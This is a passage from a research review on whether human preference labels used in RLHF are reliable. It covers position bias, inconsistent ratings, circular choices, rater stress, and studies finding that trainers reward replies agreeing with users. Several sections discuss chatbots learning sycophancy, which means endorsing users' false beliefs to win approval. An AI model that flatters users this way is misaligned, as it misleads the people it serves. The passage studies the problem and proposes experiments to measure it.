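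Randomising the order stops position from favouring one reply but doesn't entirely remove the effect of position. Suppose the correction is one point better, and trainers give whichever reply comes first a bonus of one point. They choose the correction 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an average of 69%. Fitting a model to the pooled choices gives a gap of 0.8 points instead of one.

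### Whether labels reflect preferences at all

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't express a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

The researchers examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rate replies or prompts on a 100-point scale. They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 were. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests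 differed only in wording.

The team then studied 44 cases in PRISM where identical prompts and replies received different ratings. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the figures don't show how common either problem is among labels in general.

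In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher harm ratings is the most important finding for proofs about bias, since a model of random errors around a common score would not predict it. Some of the link may be a side effect of the scale, though, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

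Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. A consistent rater can also be inaccurate. Their example is a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Such a rater would pass every consistency test, as would a trainer who always favours agreement.

### Circular preferences

If trainers prefer reply A to reply B 60% of the time and B to reply C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will prefer A to C 78% of the time, because the odds multiply to $1.5 \times 2.33 = 3.5$. A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires only that this figure be at least 70%, the larger of the other two. A rate of 65% would violate both.

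A few circular choices are not enough to reject the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who finds three replies equally good and chooses at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. With the percentages above, cycles would occur 19% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases when language models act as judges. Without the choice probabilities, we can't tell whether these rates are too high for Bradley–Terry.

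The direction of the cycles is more informative. If Bradley–Terry holds and the three choices are independent, "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as likely as the reverse. In the example, the probabilities $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.22$ and $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.78$ are both about 9%. If one direction is clearly more common in a large sample, the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used a different test, based on strong stochastic transitivity, and found violations too large to be noise in every combination of language model and dataset. The paper tested language models, but the same test would work on human trainers who compare the same replies often enough.

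The test should also analyze each trainer's data separately. As *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains, three people with consistent rankings can still form a circular majority. If they rank three replies ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward, so the learner finds out nothing about what any of the three people wants.

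### Estimating the share of biased cases

Some theorems assume that trainers are biased on at most a small share of prompts, such as 5%. To check this, a developer could draw a random sample of prompts with known answers and count those on which trainers usually choose the worse reply. Each prompt needs several labels, because even accurate trainers choose the worse reply 27% of the time when the two replies' scores differ by one point.

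Even with 15 labels per prompt, the developer can misjudge where trainers are biased. A majority of 15 accurate trainers will still choose the worse reply on about 2.7% of prompts by chance, so if the raw share of such prompts were near 5%, it would greatly overstate how common bias is. If biased trainers choose the worse reply 62% of the time, a majority of 15 will choose it on only 83% of the prompts where they are biased. The developer has to correct for both errors. The estimate also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and a learner that steers conversations may encounter different ones.

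### Evidence that trainers favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. From these features, they used logistic regression to predict which reply people had chosen.

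Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. The regression estimates the effect of matching a user's views with everything else equal, including truthfulness. It therefore doesn't measure how often trainers choose a false agreement over a true correction, the quantity that Shapira and colleagues' theorems require.

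In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, a convincing one that endorsed it and a helpful one that corrected it. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by choosing the most persuasive of 4,096 agreeing replies, so it doesn't estimate the bias on ordinary replies.

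Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question with three datasets. They used a language model to score how far each reply agreed with the user, and also to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

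| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Among pairs with unequal scores, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. The last column is the one relevant to sycophancy, and there even the direction differs between datasets.

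These results count against a general assumption that human trainers reward false agreement, and in favour of measuring the bias for each dataset and type of claim. They don't show why the datasets differ, because the prompts, replies, instructions and people all differ. The Community Alignment figures are also less precise than their 32,891 comparisons suggest, because the researchers derived those comparisons from 10,964 choices among four replies. The scoring model matched the majority of human graders on 92% of examples in one check, so its errors could matter where the gap is only 2 or 3 points.

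### Labelling replies to one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that trainers reward agreement more when they label replies to prompts they wrote themselves. If people favour replies that match their own beliefs, someone who writes a mistaken prompt will favour replies that agree with it, whereas an independent trainer may not share the mistake.

Some existing evidence fits the conjecture. Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users, has the largest gap for invalid moral claims. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which users rated sycophantic replies higher in quality. Neither result compares authors with independent trainers on the same replies.

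An experiment could make that comparison directly. Researchers would ask people about facts with known answers and have them write prompts that express their beliefs. For each prompt, the researchers would prepare one reply that agrees and one that corrects, similar in length and tone. They would then randomly assign either the prompt's author or someone else to choose between the two replies. If the conjecture is right, authors will choose the agreeing reply more often than other people do when the prompt expresses a false belief.

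The researchers should also record what the independent trainers believe. If people reward answers that match their own beliefs, independent trainers who share the misconception should choose much as the author does, and those who know the truth should choose the correction. If people are mainly being kind to the user, even trainers who know the truth should give extra reward for agreement. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first because the researchers can't assign beliefs at random.

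The experiment needs more data than a test against a fixed 50%, because it has to estimate both groups' shares. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 independent comparisons in each group. To test the whole conjecture, the researchers would then fit a reward model to each group's labels, train two copies of the same chatbot at the same $\beta$, and measure how often each endorses a false belief.

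### Stress and shifting labels

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that shared working conditions can push many trainers' labels in the same direction. It proposes that prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, may lead trainers to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support and postpone any advice.

If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from trainers in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of reply by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 20\%$ and $\delta = 15$ percentage points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%. The learned reward is then 0.12 points higher for that reply. At $\beta = 2$, this would raise a reply's probability from 30% to 35%. Correlation between trainers doesn't change the size of the shift, but makes it harder to measure.

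These values are illustrative. Nobody has yet measured $f$, $\delta$, or the correlation between RLHF trainers' labels. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people who compare chatbot replies. The paper's planned pilot study won't settle the matter, because it would measure the emotional style of three versions of Tülu 3. GPT-4o, not people, judged the new comparisons used to train that model.

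The paper predicts that trainers' preference for unconditional support grows with their exposure to distressing material. Companies that keep records of who labelled what, and when, could check this. Researchers could get stronger evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns people to read distressing or neutral material, then has both groups judge the same replies. If the distressing material shifted preferences by 15 percentage points from an even split, about 170 independent comparisons per group would be enough to detect it. Such a study would need ethical review, and a short session might not reproduce the effects of months of strain.

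### The need for an outside standard

Tests that repeat items, swap their order or look for circular choices need only the trainers' answers. They can refute an assumption about how trainers choose, but they can't show that trainers favour the wrong reply, because a bias and an accurate preference can produce the same labels. High reliability doesn't distinguish the two either. *LLMAdBench* (2026) split its human judgements of adverts in chatbot replies into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97, but a bias that everyone shared would appear in both halves.

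Measuring bias requires someone to supply the right answers. This is feasible when the question is whether muscle can turn into fat, but much harder when it is whether a reply to a grieving person is too comforting.

Developers sometimes use their own judgement as the standard for choosing trainers. When OpenAI selected trainers for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Such a check can't detect a bias that the applicants and researchers share.
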